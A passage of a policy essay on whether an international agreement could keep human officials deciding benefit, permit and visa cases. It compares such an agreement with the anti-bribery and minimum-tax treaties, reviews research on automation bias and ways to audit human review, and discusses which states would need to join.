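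Nephew (2026) concluded in *A Year Later* that the pause, staff cuts and reversals of sanctions had together weakened American enforcement and leadership. The loss matters well beyond American companies, because the United States had often prosecuted foreign ones. In Crippa and colleagues' data, it acted first in 231 cases in which the company came from one foreign country and the official from another.

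Some enforcement continued. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 a former sales manager at an aircraft-maintenance company pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America, though prosecutors had announced those charges in 2013. On 16 November the Justice Department announced its first case under a newer law, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026). That law punishes foreign officials for demanding bribes, which gives a government worried about its companies' competitiveness good reason to prefer it.

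The treaty also survived. No other member used the pause as a reason to leave, and in March 2025 Britain, France and Switzerland formed a joint task force of anti-corruption prosecutors. In *Obstacles to Europe’s Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, Kozlov (2026) sees a European commitment to maintain the standard without the United States but warns of obstacles. It is too early to tell whether companies now bribe more. In the worldwide study, stricter enforcement took about two years to affect the number of cases, and weaker enforcement may take as long.

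### A tax that others can collect

Governments have also undercut one another on company tax. The average rate fell from about 40 per cent in 1980 to about 24 per cent in 2020, partly because a multinational can report its profits in a low-tax country while its customers and staff are elsewhere. In October 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that multinationals with yearly revenue of at least 750 million euros should pay at least 15 per cent tax in every country where they operate.

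The agreement can work without every country's cooperation. Suppose a German group earns 100 million euros in a country that taxes the profit at 5 per cent. The group pays 5 million there, and Germany then collects another 10 million to bring the total up to the 15 per cent minimum. If the group's home country does not apply the rule, other participating countries where the group operates can collect the money instead. The low-tax country can also keep the 10 million from going to other countries by charging it first.

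This removes the incentive to undercut neighbours that governments had in the two-state example. A country that keeps its 5 per cent rate no longer attracts the group, because the group pays 15 million either way, and the country gives up 10 million in revenue.

Some of the countries that had benefited most from low taxes responded as this reasoning predicts. Ireland, whose 12.5 per cent rate had attracted many American companies, introduced a top-up tax that raised the rate for large groups to 15 per cent from 2024. Bermuda, which previously had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15 per cent for large multinationals from 2025.

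To monitor compliance, governments review one another's laws and require each group to report its profits and taxes country by country in a standard return. The first returns were not due until June 2026, so there is little direct evidence yet of how much profit has moved. In January 2024, before the United States obtained its exemption, the OECD used a model to project that the minimum tax would raise between 155 and 192 billion dollars a year.

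The agreement had gaps from the start. Companies can exclude some profit from the calculation, based on their payroll and buildings, so countries can still use low taxes to compete for real factories. Certain tax credits also count more favourably than an ordinary tax cut. A government that can no longer offer a 5 per cent rate may offer a subsidy instead, and the difference to the company will probably be small.

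### The exemption for American companies

The United States helped negotiate the agreement, but Congress never adopted it. In January 2025 President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States. That spring Congress considered higher taxes on investors from countries that used the new rules against American companies. On 28 June the G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups, and Congress dropped the proposal. The wider group, by then more than 140 countries, accepted the arrangement in January 2026.

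When an American group earns lightly taxed profits in one country, other countries may no longer collect the missing tax. A country may still charge its own top-up on what an American group earns within its borders, so Ireland and Bermuda can keep their new taxes. American groups are exempt on the grounds that the United States already has a minimum tax on their foreign profits. But that tax combines profits from all countries. An American group that pays 25 per cent in Germany and 5 per cent on the same amount in a low-tax country averages 15 per cent and would probably owe nothing more, while a German group in the same position would owe the top-up on its low-taxed profits.

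European companies can therefore complain about the minimum tax in roughly the way American companies complained about bribery in the 1980s. The agreement gave its members an unusually good way to act against outsiders, but the most powerful outsider threatened to retaliate until they agreed not to use it against that country. The agreement probably still restrains smaller tax havens, which can't make a comparable threat.

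### Does the comparison hold for a benefits office?

All three agreements concern activity that crosses borders. Goods made by badly paid workers compete abroad with goods made by better-paid ones, companies from different countries bid for the same contract, and accountants move profits between countries. A human-decision requirement, by contrast, applies to a state's own offices, which changes who notices the penalty and what other states can do about it.

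| Agreement | Who has to change | Who suffers if a state acts alone | What members can do about outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour conventions | Mainly employers | Exporters and their workers | Very little through the ILO |
| Anti-Bribery Convention | Companies operating abroad | Companies that lose contracts | Prosecute foreign companies within their jurisdiction |
| Minimum tax | Multinationals and low-tax states | Treasuries that lose revenue | Collect the missing tax, except from American groups |
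| Human-decision requirement | The state's own agencies | Taxpayers, and perhaps companies waiting for permits | Nothing similar |

American companies could name the contracts they believed they had lost, and had the money and motive to complain to Congress. Investors who go elsewhere because a permit is slow rarely say why. Without a group that can point to its losses, a government has less reason to seek an agreement and less evidence that one is working.

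The bribery treaty also worked by getting governments to act against companies. When reviewers embarrassed Australia for having brought only one case, the remedy was to prosecute more. A government that broke a human-decision requirement would instead have to act against its own agency, often over a practice its finance ministry had encouraged to save money. Independent bodies can sometimes force a government to act. Austria's data protection authority tried to do so over the employment service's scoring system, but the dispute spent years in the courts.

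The way the minimum tax is enforced has no equivalent in public administration. Germany can collect the tax that another country leaves uncollected from a multinational group because the group has an office and a bank account in Germany. Germany cannot send officials to read the files of another country's benefit claimants. It could refuse to recognise automated foreign decisions that have effects in Germany, such as certificates or court judgments, but most benefit decisions have no effects there.

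Leakage would also be less of a problem for states that want to keep human decision-makers than it was under the bribery treaty. When an American company refuses to pay a bribe, another company can still win the contract, but no other country gains a claimant when Germany takes three months over a disability claim. The treaty's worst result could therefore recur only for decisions such as permits and skilled-worker visas, where an applicant can go to another country.

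The labour agreement, the least successful of the three, may therefore be the best comparison for a benefits office. Labour law covers conduct inside a country's borders, and a government can relax it by enforcing it less, without changing the statute. A human-decision requirement is even easier to weaken in practice, because the agency that would save the money also controls how long its officials spend on each file. The third phase of the bribery reviews suggests that outside scrutiny can narrow the gap between law and practice, at least when reviewers look at individual cases. But those reviewers could count investigations and prosecutions, which is easier than judging how carefully an official read a file.

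## Can anyone check that a human really decides?

A state could break an agreement to keep human decision-makers without anyone noticing. In the earlier example, a state whose officials signed each claim after five minutes instead of deciding it properly would save 97 per cent of the staff time. It could still truthfully report that an official signs every decision. Its treaty partners would go on paying officials to decide each claim properly.

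### Two minutes for each case

An official with 200 cases in a seven-hour day has 2.1 minutes for each. That is enough time to read the software's recommendation and perhaps the doctor's letter about the claimant with multiple sclerosis, but not to telephone and ask about the bad days. If the official spends 15 minutes on each of ten difficult files, the other 190 claimants get about 85 seconds each.

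Haste makes automation bias worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an older review of aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to attend to. The bias can lead an official to miss a problem because the software raised no alert, or to follow wrong advice even though the file contradicts it.

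### Forty-one policies and little evidence behind them

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of software used by governments. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned American tools for assessing risk in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defined that word precisely.

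Green then compared the policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Police officers in London, for instance, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, regularly overrode tools that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which raised detention rates, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

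The judges are relevant to an agreement because they were clearly making their own decisions. An inspector would have found plenty of proof of human control, though that control often made the decisions worse.

Green wants governments to keep human oversight rather than let software decide alone. An agency would first have to justify using the software at all, with evidence that the planned human review works, and then get public approval. The review of the research covers selected studies, many about courts and police, and gives no average for how many errors people catch. It is hard to dispute, though, that few of the policies cited any evidence that human review works.

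### Experiments on officials and professionals

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result. Participants in that experiment were also more inclined to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whichever source it came from.

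The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and they showed neither tendency. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, recent news can affect a test of human review, and a good result may not last. The comparison with a human expert also cannot identify officials who accept both kinds of advice too easily. They would show no special trust in algorithms but would still miss the errors.

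The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers trained software to predict how well each person had done. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one of these "applicants" from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the person they chose had performed well.

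Of the professionals, 460 had no software to help them, 474 had a "fair" system that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 had a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had.

Even when the software's advice clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. They followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Without software, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair system removed that preference, while the discriminatory one led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

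Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice that is better than one's own judgement. The software's bias still affected decisions even though participants disagreed with it 45 per cent of the time, a rate that would make an agency look as if its officials were firmly in control. The task was artificial, since nobody can tell from a stranger's age and income how fast they can add. In follow-up interviews, however, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of what was fair, which also happens in real offices. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends clear guidelines on when to override the software, and showing decision-makers data on their own record.

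In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices reflected the bias in the advice. The bias in their choices fell by 13 per cent when participants began with a test of their own unconscious associations.

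### Newer AI and more persuasive advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they already thought well of AI. Nevada's procedure for unemployment claims creates the first condition, because disagreeing with the tool takes a referee more work than signing.

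Language models also explain themselves fluently, which makes their advice more believable, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. Explanations can do harm when the advice is wrong. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Wrong recommendations with simple, readable explanations made their choices significantly less accurate.

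A different kind of explanation, about the fairness of the AI's advice, may help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested people making parole decisions and found that this information made their decisions fairer. It measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which also counts agreement with good advice.

None of these experiments gave a benefits official a full case analysis written by a current language model. Such models make fewer obvious mistakes than the systems in most of the research, which is good for claimants but probably makes officials less vigilant. The EDPS notes that people who supervise a system that rarely makes errors become less attentive over time.

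### When reviewers did catch the errors

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate with the help of a tool that scores how likely a child is to be removed from home. An evaluation that Green cites found that the staff overrode many of the tool's errors. They could check the score against what the caller had reported.

Expertise seems to matter too. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited people on Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, who had no knowledge of the task and no stake in it. The other four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Laboratory results may therefore overstate automation bias among officials.

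But even experts can be misled by AI. The EDPS describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were. Practice alone is not enough either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds, even when they were told how the algorithm worked. According to the EDPS, training that shows people actual failures of the system has worked better.

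Officials must also feel free to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the group but rarely did, even though they were specialists doing their normal job, often with the claimant in front of them. They had heavy workloads, little training and no clear rules on when to make changes, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes research in which a trainer warned staff against correcting profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

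### What an override rate leaves out

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, which is how often officials reject the software's recommendation. It does not show how many recommendations were wrong, or whether the ones officials rejected were among them. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, 500 of them wrong, and officials reject 200. They caught at most 40 per cent of the errors, but nobody could work that out from the override rate of 2 per cent alone.

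| Overrides of wrong recommendations | Overrides of correct recommendations | Errors caught | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 40% | 300 |
| 100 | 100 | 20% | 500 |
| 50 | 150 | 10% | 600 |

All three offices would publish the same override rate. In the second office, human review achieves nothing overall, and in the third, claimants would be better off with the software alone.

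A very low override rate is also ambiguous. An external audit of VioGén, the Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its assessments in 95 per cent of cases. They may have trusted it blindly, or it may have been right about 95 per cent of the time. The Dutch authority sensibly treats the rate as a starting point for further investigation. A treaty that set a minimum override rate would do more harm than good, because an agency could meet it by overturning correct recommendations at random.

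Hiding the software's output from officials is more informative. The Dutch authority suggests having officials decide some cases before they see it, and comparing the results. Suppose an agency randomly divides 1,000 flagged disability claims, shows officials the flag on half of them and hides it on the rest. If officials refuse 96 per cent of the first half and 60 per cent of the second, seeing the flag raised the refusal rate by about 36 percentage points. SCHUFA left national courts to determine how strongly a decision draws on a score, and this test comes close to measuring that, though it doesn't show which refusals were correct.

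### An audit with planted errors

Airports test whether baggage screeners notice threats. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. The Dutch authority recommends a similar test, which it calls mystery shopping, for decisions about people. An organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether its officials notice. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also includes regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond.

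Suppose an auditor slips 100 files with wrong recommendations into the normal workload, and officials catch 35. The estimated detection rate is then 35 per cent, with the usual margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100), or about 9 percentage points. The true rate for errors of this kind therefore probably lies between 26 and 44 per cent. Planting 400 errors instead of 100 would halve the margin.

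The margin of error limits comparisons between states. If officials in a second country catch 45 of 100 planted errors, ten points more than the first, the margin of error on that difference is more than 13 points, so nobody could say with confidence that the second country's officials are better. The audit could still show that both countries fall well short of a standard such as 70 per cent.

The auditor also needs files with correct recommendations, because an official who rejected everything would catch all 100 errors. An official who rejected 35 of the wrong recommendations and 30 of 100 correct ones would barely be telling them apart. The difficulty of the errors also matters. Almost anyone would notice a birth year of 2091 in a claimant's file, but few would notice that a doctor's letter describes the claimant's condition on a good day. An agency that plants its own errors can adjust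 their difficulty to get the score it wants, so somebody else has to choose them, preferably by copying mistakes that appeals have uncovered.

The EDPS limits planted errors to tests that neither affect individuals nor impair the officials' work, which suggests using invented claimants or stopping the file before a letter goes out. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make officials less willing to question an algorithm, as happened in Poland. An audit that reports results for a whole office, without naming officials, would reduce that risk.

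If the result is poor, the agency can add a second reviewer, which the EDPS checklist recommends for decisions with legal effects. If each reviewer independently caught 35 per cent of errors, the two together would catch about 58 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because both would tend to miss the same subtle errors. The staff cost would also double.

Even a perfect detection rate would not show whether the claimant had a hearing or whether anyone would be accountable for a refusal, and people want both from a human decision.

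### Registers, time records, appeals and courts

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. These can show that a system exists and what it is for, but the agency writes the entry. The Dutch register was still voluntary in July 2025, when the small municipality of Beuningen noted in its AI policy that it had listed three algorithms (Gemeente Beuningen, 2025). An outsider could not tell from this whether the municipality used others.

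Even a national regulator with legal powers may learn little by asking. In March 2025 the Dutch Data Protection Authority questioned the tax administration, which had run the childcare benefits system, about the software it uses to select tax returns and other cases for extra attention. According to the authority's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the tax administration had more than 100 such tools in use, the oldest from the mid-1990s, and for more than 15 per cent it did not know when they had been introduced.

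The tax administration reported human involvement for more than three-quarters of the tools and none for almost 15 per cent, and it did not know about a few. Fewer than 10 per cent of the tools had been through the data protection impact assessment that should record how people are involved. The authority told the tax administration to investigate whether the human involvement was meaningful and asked for a plan by 1 December 2025. If the tax administration could not say what its own staff did, a foreign government could not find out by reading its annual report.

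Time records are harder to fake. A case system can log when an official opened a file, which documents they looked at and when they signed. The Dutch authority sets no minimum time, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it asks how many cases officials handle each day and whether they have targets. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and a rule that people on oversight duty do nothing else. Logs can show that an official had too little time to read a file, such as 2.1 minutes for a 40-page medical file, but not that an official who kept it open for half an hour was reading it.

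Staff numbers allow a rougher version of the same check without access to the agency's computers. Suppose a country has 60 officials to decide 100,000 disability claims a year, and each works 1,600 hours. They have at most 58 minutes per claim. If the budget later shows six officials for the same caseload, they have less than six minutes. The government could hide this by counting clerks from other departments, but it would have to get the false figures past its own auditors, parliament and unions.

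Appeal figures show what happened to people who objected. If reviewers overturn 40 per cent of the refusals they see, something is wrong with the first decisions. A low number of appeals is harder to interpret, since officials may be deciding well or claimants may not understand the refusal letter. Successful appeals don't necessarily change the system either, as the Robodebt tribunal cases showed.

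A court can examine a single case most closely. It can order the agency to hand over its logs and question the official under oath about what they read. The outcome depends largely on how much human involvement the judges consider sufficient. The supreme courts of Indiana in 2010 and Wisconsin in 2016 allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges formally kept their discretion. An official with 2.1 minutes per case would also meet that condition. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court demanded more in the case about jobseekers' scores, and the Dutch authority cites its judgment to show that an agency must also train and instruct its staff not to adopt results uncritically. But such judgments are still rare, and the Austrian one came more than three years after the regulator's ban.

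### What a foreign government could rely on

The guidance from the Dutch authority and the EDPS helps organisations that want their human review to work. The Dutch authority published its final version on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The EDPS describes its checklist as a self-assessment tool that is not designed for formal compliance checks. But a treaty partner has to consider an agency that would rather save the money, and that agency holds most of the evidence.

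| Check | What it can establish | Who controls the evidence | Use to a foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm register | That a system exists | The agency | Low |
| Override rate | That officials sometimes disagree | The agency | Low |
| Time records | That a review was too short | The agency | Moderate, if an outsider can inspect the raw logs |
| Staff and caseload totals | The most time officials could have had | Finance ministry, auditors, parliament | Good for detecting gross cheating |
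| Appeal results | That many first decisions were wrong | Tribunals | Moderate |
| Court judgments | What happened in particular cases | Courts | Good but slow and rare |
| Planted-error audit | The share of errors officials catch | Whoever chooses the files | Good if that body is independent |

A foreign government could start with staff and caseload totals, which are cheap to collect and available every year. It could use them to detect a state whose officials sign decisions without making them, which is the form of cheating that saves the most. It could not use them to tell whether officials with the same amount of time were careful or bored.

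Only a planted-error audit measures that difference, and a foreign government could rely on one only under fairly demanding conditions. An independent body, such as a data protection authority or a national audit office, would have to choose the files and insert them without warning throughout the year, because officials who expect an inspection will temporarily take more time over each file. It would then publish the raw counts, including the number of correct recommendations that officials rejected. Foreign experts could help design the errors and observe the scoring. Using invented claimants would make this easier, because no real person's medical records would cross a border.

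Countries' benefit rules differ too much for them all to use the same 100 files, so their detection rates would never be strictly comparable. Comparing one country's results from year to year would be more reliable. If its officials caught 60 per cent of planted errors one year and 30 per cent the next, on files of similar difficulty, its partners would have good reason to ask what had changed.

No existing agreement provides for such audits. The Framework Convention relies on governments' reports on themselves. The bribery treaty's reviewers come closest, but they study past prosecutions and do not test anyone. A government that let outsiders plant errors in its benefits office would accept more intrusion than any agreement described so far requires, and it would risk publishing proof that its officials miss most of the errors they are supposed to catch.

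## Which states would have to join, and what would keep them in?

A state that stays out of an agreement harms the member states only if it automates its decisions and competes with them for something they could lose. That is unlikely for disability claims but possible for factory permits and skilled-worker visas.

### Whose absence would cost members most?

In the two-state example, a state that kept human decision-makers lost 40 points whatever others did, and up to 30 more if its rivals automated. Suppose that, for factory permits, a small European state would lose 15 of those 30 points to its neighbours, 9 to the United States, 3 to the United Arab Emirates and 3 to everyone else. Joining is worthwhile only if the state values human decisions at more than 40 points plus whatever it would still lose to states outside the agreement.

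| Who else has joined | Points still lost to outsiders | Joining pays if human decisions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | More than 70 |
| Neighbours | 15 | More than 55 |
| Neighbours and the United States | 6 | More than 46 |
| Neighbours, the United States and the Emirates | 3 | More than 43 |
| Everyone | 0 | More than 40 |

On these invented figures, a government that values human decisions at 60 needs only its neighbours to join, and one that values them at 50 also needs the United States. Once the neighbours and the United States have joined, whether the Emirates sign matters only to a government that values human decisions at between 43 and 46.

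A state outside the agreement that still keeps human officials does not put members at a disadvantage, so whether a government keeps them can matter more than whether it signs.

Most EU states' closest competitors are other EU states, so they could adopt a common rule as EU law without a treaty. They have shown little interest in doing so. The Council's drafts of the Digital Omnibus leave each government free to authorise automated decisions by national law.

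### The United States and China

The United States signed the Framework Convention in September 2024, under President Biden. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the country totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called the same day for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks.

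Trump repeated the point to leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen on 19 November, but news outlets disagree about one word. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, has him opposing "any form of robust regulation", which would include domestic law. *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), in Hürriyet Daily News, has "globalist" instead of "robust", which would make the sentence about rules made with other countries. "Globalist" fits the UN speech better, and it also fits American practice, since the 2025 federal memorandum still requires human oversight of high-impact systems.

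Neither speech was about officials who decide benefit claims. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Trump worries that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. A promise to have a person read disability files would hardly affect that race, but a government that objects to international rules in general is unlikely to make an exception for a minor one. Member states may therefore find it easier to accept the United States staying out than to persuade it to join, at least while its agencies keep their present rules.

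China's leader sounds more favourable. At the Shenzhen talks, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He also urged APEC leaders to "encourage the broad application of AI", according to the speech printed in People's Daily Online's *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because a government can keep firm control of a system that decides millions of cases. Such control does not ensure that a claimant can reach an official.

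China is also building its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi announced in July 2026 with 29 founding signatories. He said AI should be "secure and controllable". Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) describes plans to coordinate rules and technical standards and to offer 5,000 training places for developing countries, but mentions no duty to keep human officials deciding cases.

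China and the Emirates cannot currently sign the Framework Convention. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the states that took part in the negotiations may sign. Other states can join only once the treaty is in force and every party agrees to invite them. A new agreement meant to include China or the Emirates would need a different host, perhaps the UN. Xi wants other governments to recognise the UN's role, but Trump has just rejected its proposals.

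Both powers belong to APEC. Two days before the leaders met, the Chinese chair of its senior officials said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, with a focus on safe deployment (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026). Trump's speech suggests that this consensus did not include binding rules.

### Governments that advertise speed

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in promising automation. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced a plan to move half of government sectors and services to agentic AI (software that carries out a series of steps on its own) within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Ministers and directors general will be assessed partly on how fast they make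 the change.

That assessment gives a minister a personal reason to remove officials, whereas a minister in a state that joined an agreement would have a duty to keep them. The announcement names no rival whose restraint would change the Emirati plan. Its stated aims are lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services, which the government would want whatever other states did. The government also wants to be first in the world, which would be easier if other governments promised to go slowly.

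The first phase covers services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to a later statement from the Dubai Media Office. Foreign competition is most plausible in services for residents and businesses, since about nine in ten people in the Emirates are foreign nationals and the country works hard to attract companies. On 25 November 2026 the government added FedAI, a platform intended to help build the "fastest, most efficient government" (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026).

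It is less clear how many decisions the Emirates will leave to software. The April statement also calls AI a partner that will "support decisions", and the government plans to train 80,000 federal employees. Huda Al Hashimi, an official, used the slogan "Human leads, AI enables" at an August workshop, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). If software renews licences and officials still decide refusals, the programme could meet its target and still comply with a rule that covers only adverse decisions.

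Albania also advertises automation. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online portal, as a "minister" for public procurement. Rama said it would gradually take over awarding public contracts and make tenders free of corruption. Reuters noted at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a person is still legally accountable for it.

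Albania then signed the Framework Convention on 15 June 2026, according to the Dutch treaty record. This does not necessarily contradict its support for automation, because the treaty does not require a human decision, and a company that loses a tender will often have suffered no breach of human rights. Albania's signature is therefore weak evidence that governments in favour of automation would accept a stricter agreement.

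Albania's negotiations to join the EU give it a much stronger reason than the treaty does to adopt European rules. As a member, it would have to apply Article 22 of the GDPR to decisions about people, though not to tenders between companies. Few other governments have a prospect of EU membership, and the United Arab Emirates and China do not.

### If rivalry is strongest in defence

The Framework Convention excludes defence and much national security work, which is a serious gap in the competition-based case for an agreement. If fear of rivals leads states to remove officials from government, the treaty does not cover the areas where that fear is most reasonable.

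Rival states have made narrow promises even about military uses of AI. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no inspections, and neither leader wanted to hand over that decision anyway. The following month, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to three, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that set up consultations on autonomous weapons but contained no prohibitions.

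The objection has little force for most decisions that governments make about people, which concern benefits, taxes, schooling, licences and housing, because foreign competition over these is weak. A state can keep an official in charge of disability refusals whether or not its air force automates. The money is also too small to matter much to the military balance. The 11.5 million euros a year that full human decisions cost in the earlier example would not buy one modern fighter aircraft.

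But this reply also weakens the case for a treaty. If few states lose anything to foreign rivals by keeping their benefits officials, few need an agreement to keep them. Decisions on visas and border checks are an intermediate case, because countries compete for some of the applicants and security services supply some of the scores. A government could also label a civilian system as a security one to escape the rule. Negotiators could limit this by listing the covered decisions, so that a refusal of citizenship, for example, would stay covered even if a security service had contributed to it.

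### What the EU's adequacy decisions can buy

The main existing incentive is the EU's adequacy decision. Under Article 45 of the GDPR, the European Commission can find that a country outside the EU protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard. Companies may then send data there as freely as within the EU. Otherwise, they need special contracts or other safeguards. The New Economics Foundation and University College London estimated in a 2020 study that losing adequacy would cost British companies between £1 billion and £1.6 billion.

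The Article 29 Working Party's *Adequacy Referential* (WP254, last revised in February 2018) sets out what EU regulators look for in a country's law, including its rules on solely automated decisions with legal or significant effects. The law should allow such decisions only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract, and give people a right not to be subject to decisions that fail those conditions. It must also let people learn the reasons and logic behind a decision, correct wrong information, and contest a decision based on incorrect facts.

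WP254 does not list human intervention among those safeguards. A country could apparently satisfy the document's wording by having another program handle appeals, although the Commission might well object. WP254 also predates the SCHUFA judgment, which called for human intervention.

The Commission has applied even these criteria leniently. When it approved data transfers to Japan in January 2019, it acknowledged that Japanese data protection law had no general rules on automated decisions. It reasoned that a European company with a direct relationship to the customer would usually make any such decision and would be bound by the GDPR. That may be enough for data transfers, but it does nothing to keep human decision-makers in Japanese ministries.

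The United Kingdom is the better test, because it loosened its rules while it held an adequacy decision. On 19 December 2025, the Commission renewed the decision until 27 December 2031. It knew about the looser rules but still found the level of protection essentially equivalent, because safeguards for people affected and stricter conditions for sensitive data remained.

The new British articles took effect only in February 2026, so the Commission judged their text without seeing how they worked in practice. Two months before the renewal, the European Data Protection Board had asked the Commission to examine ministers' powers to change the rules by regulation, including the rules on automated decisions, and to monitor how ministers used those powers. If a minister used them to accept a quick signature as meaningful involvement, the Commission would have to decide whether the change justified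 endangering data flows.

The threat of losing adequacy may still have limited how far Britain weakened Article 22. In 2021 the government consulted on removing the article altogether, but it dropped the idea the following year. Most respondents had opposed removal, so adequacy was probably one of several considerations. Britain kept roughly a right to have automated decisions reviewed on request.

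Adequacy decisions have two further weaknesses as a way to enforce a stricter agreement. If the Commission withdrew one, companies would bear most of the harm, while the agency that broke the rule would keep its savings from automation. The decisions for Canada and the United States also cover only certain companies, so they don't apply to a Canadian benefits office. The EU could add human intervention to its adequacy criteria and extend future adequacy decisions to public bodies, but it would first have to explain why it lets its own member states automate the same administrative decisions.

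Trade preferences could also give poorer countries a reason to join. The EU's GSP+ scheme cuts tariffs for some of those that ratify and apply 27 international conventions, including the ILO's fundamental ones. The EU could add a human-decision agreement to that list. Countries would probably ratify it quickly, but experience with labour standards gives little reason to expect that they would change their practices.

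### Terms that might hold an agreement together

The Framework Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force but doesn't name particular states, so a government worried about one neighbour has no assurance that the neighbour will join. An agreement could instead take effect only once named competitors have joined. This would protect early members from being undercut, but it would also let any named state block the agreement. The treaty banning nuclear tests, opened for signature in 1996, has never entered into force because all 44 listed states must ratify it and some have not.

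The Anti-Bribery Convention used a better formula, which no single exporter could block. It required ratification by five of the ten largest exporters that together accounted for at least 60 per cent of the ten countries' combined exports. If this condition was not met by the end of 1998, as few as two willing signatories could bring the convention into force between themselves. An agreement on human decision-makers could set similar thresholds, using shares of foreign investment for its rules on permits and shares of skilled migration for its rules on visas. Its rules on benefits could start with whichever states were ready.

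Requiring humans only for adverse decisions would make membership cheaper and the competitive penalty smaller. If a country grants 9,000 of 10,000 permit applications, software can issue those the same day and officials need to read only the other 1,000. An investor with a sound application would face no delay. But governments would be tempted to avoid refusals by leaving claims undecided, or by granting them and demanding the money back later. The agreement would therefore have to count long delays, partial awards and repayment demands as adverse decisions. Some governments would also object more to software granting applications by mistake than to slow decisions.

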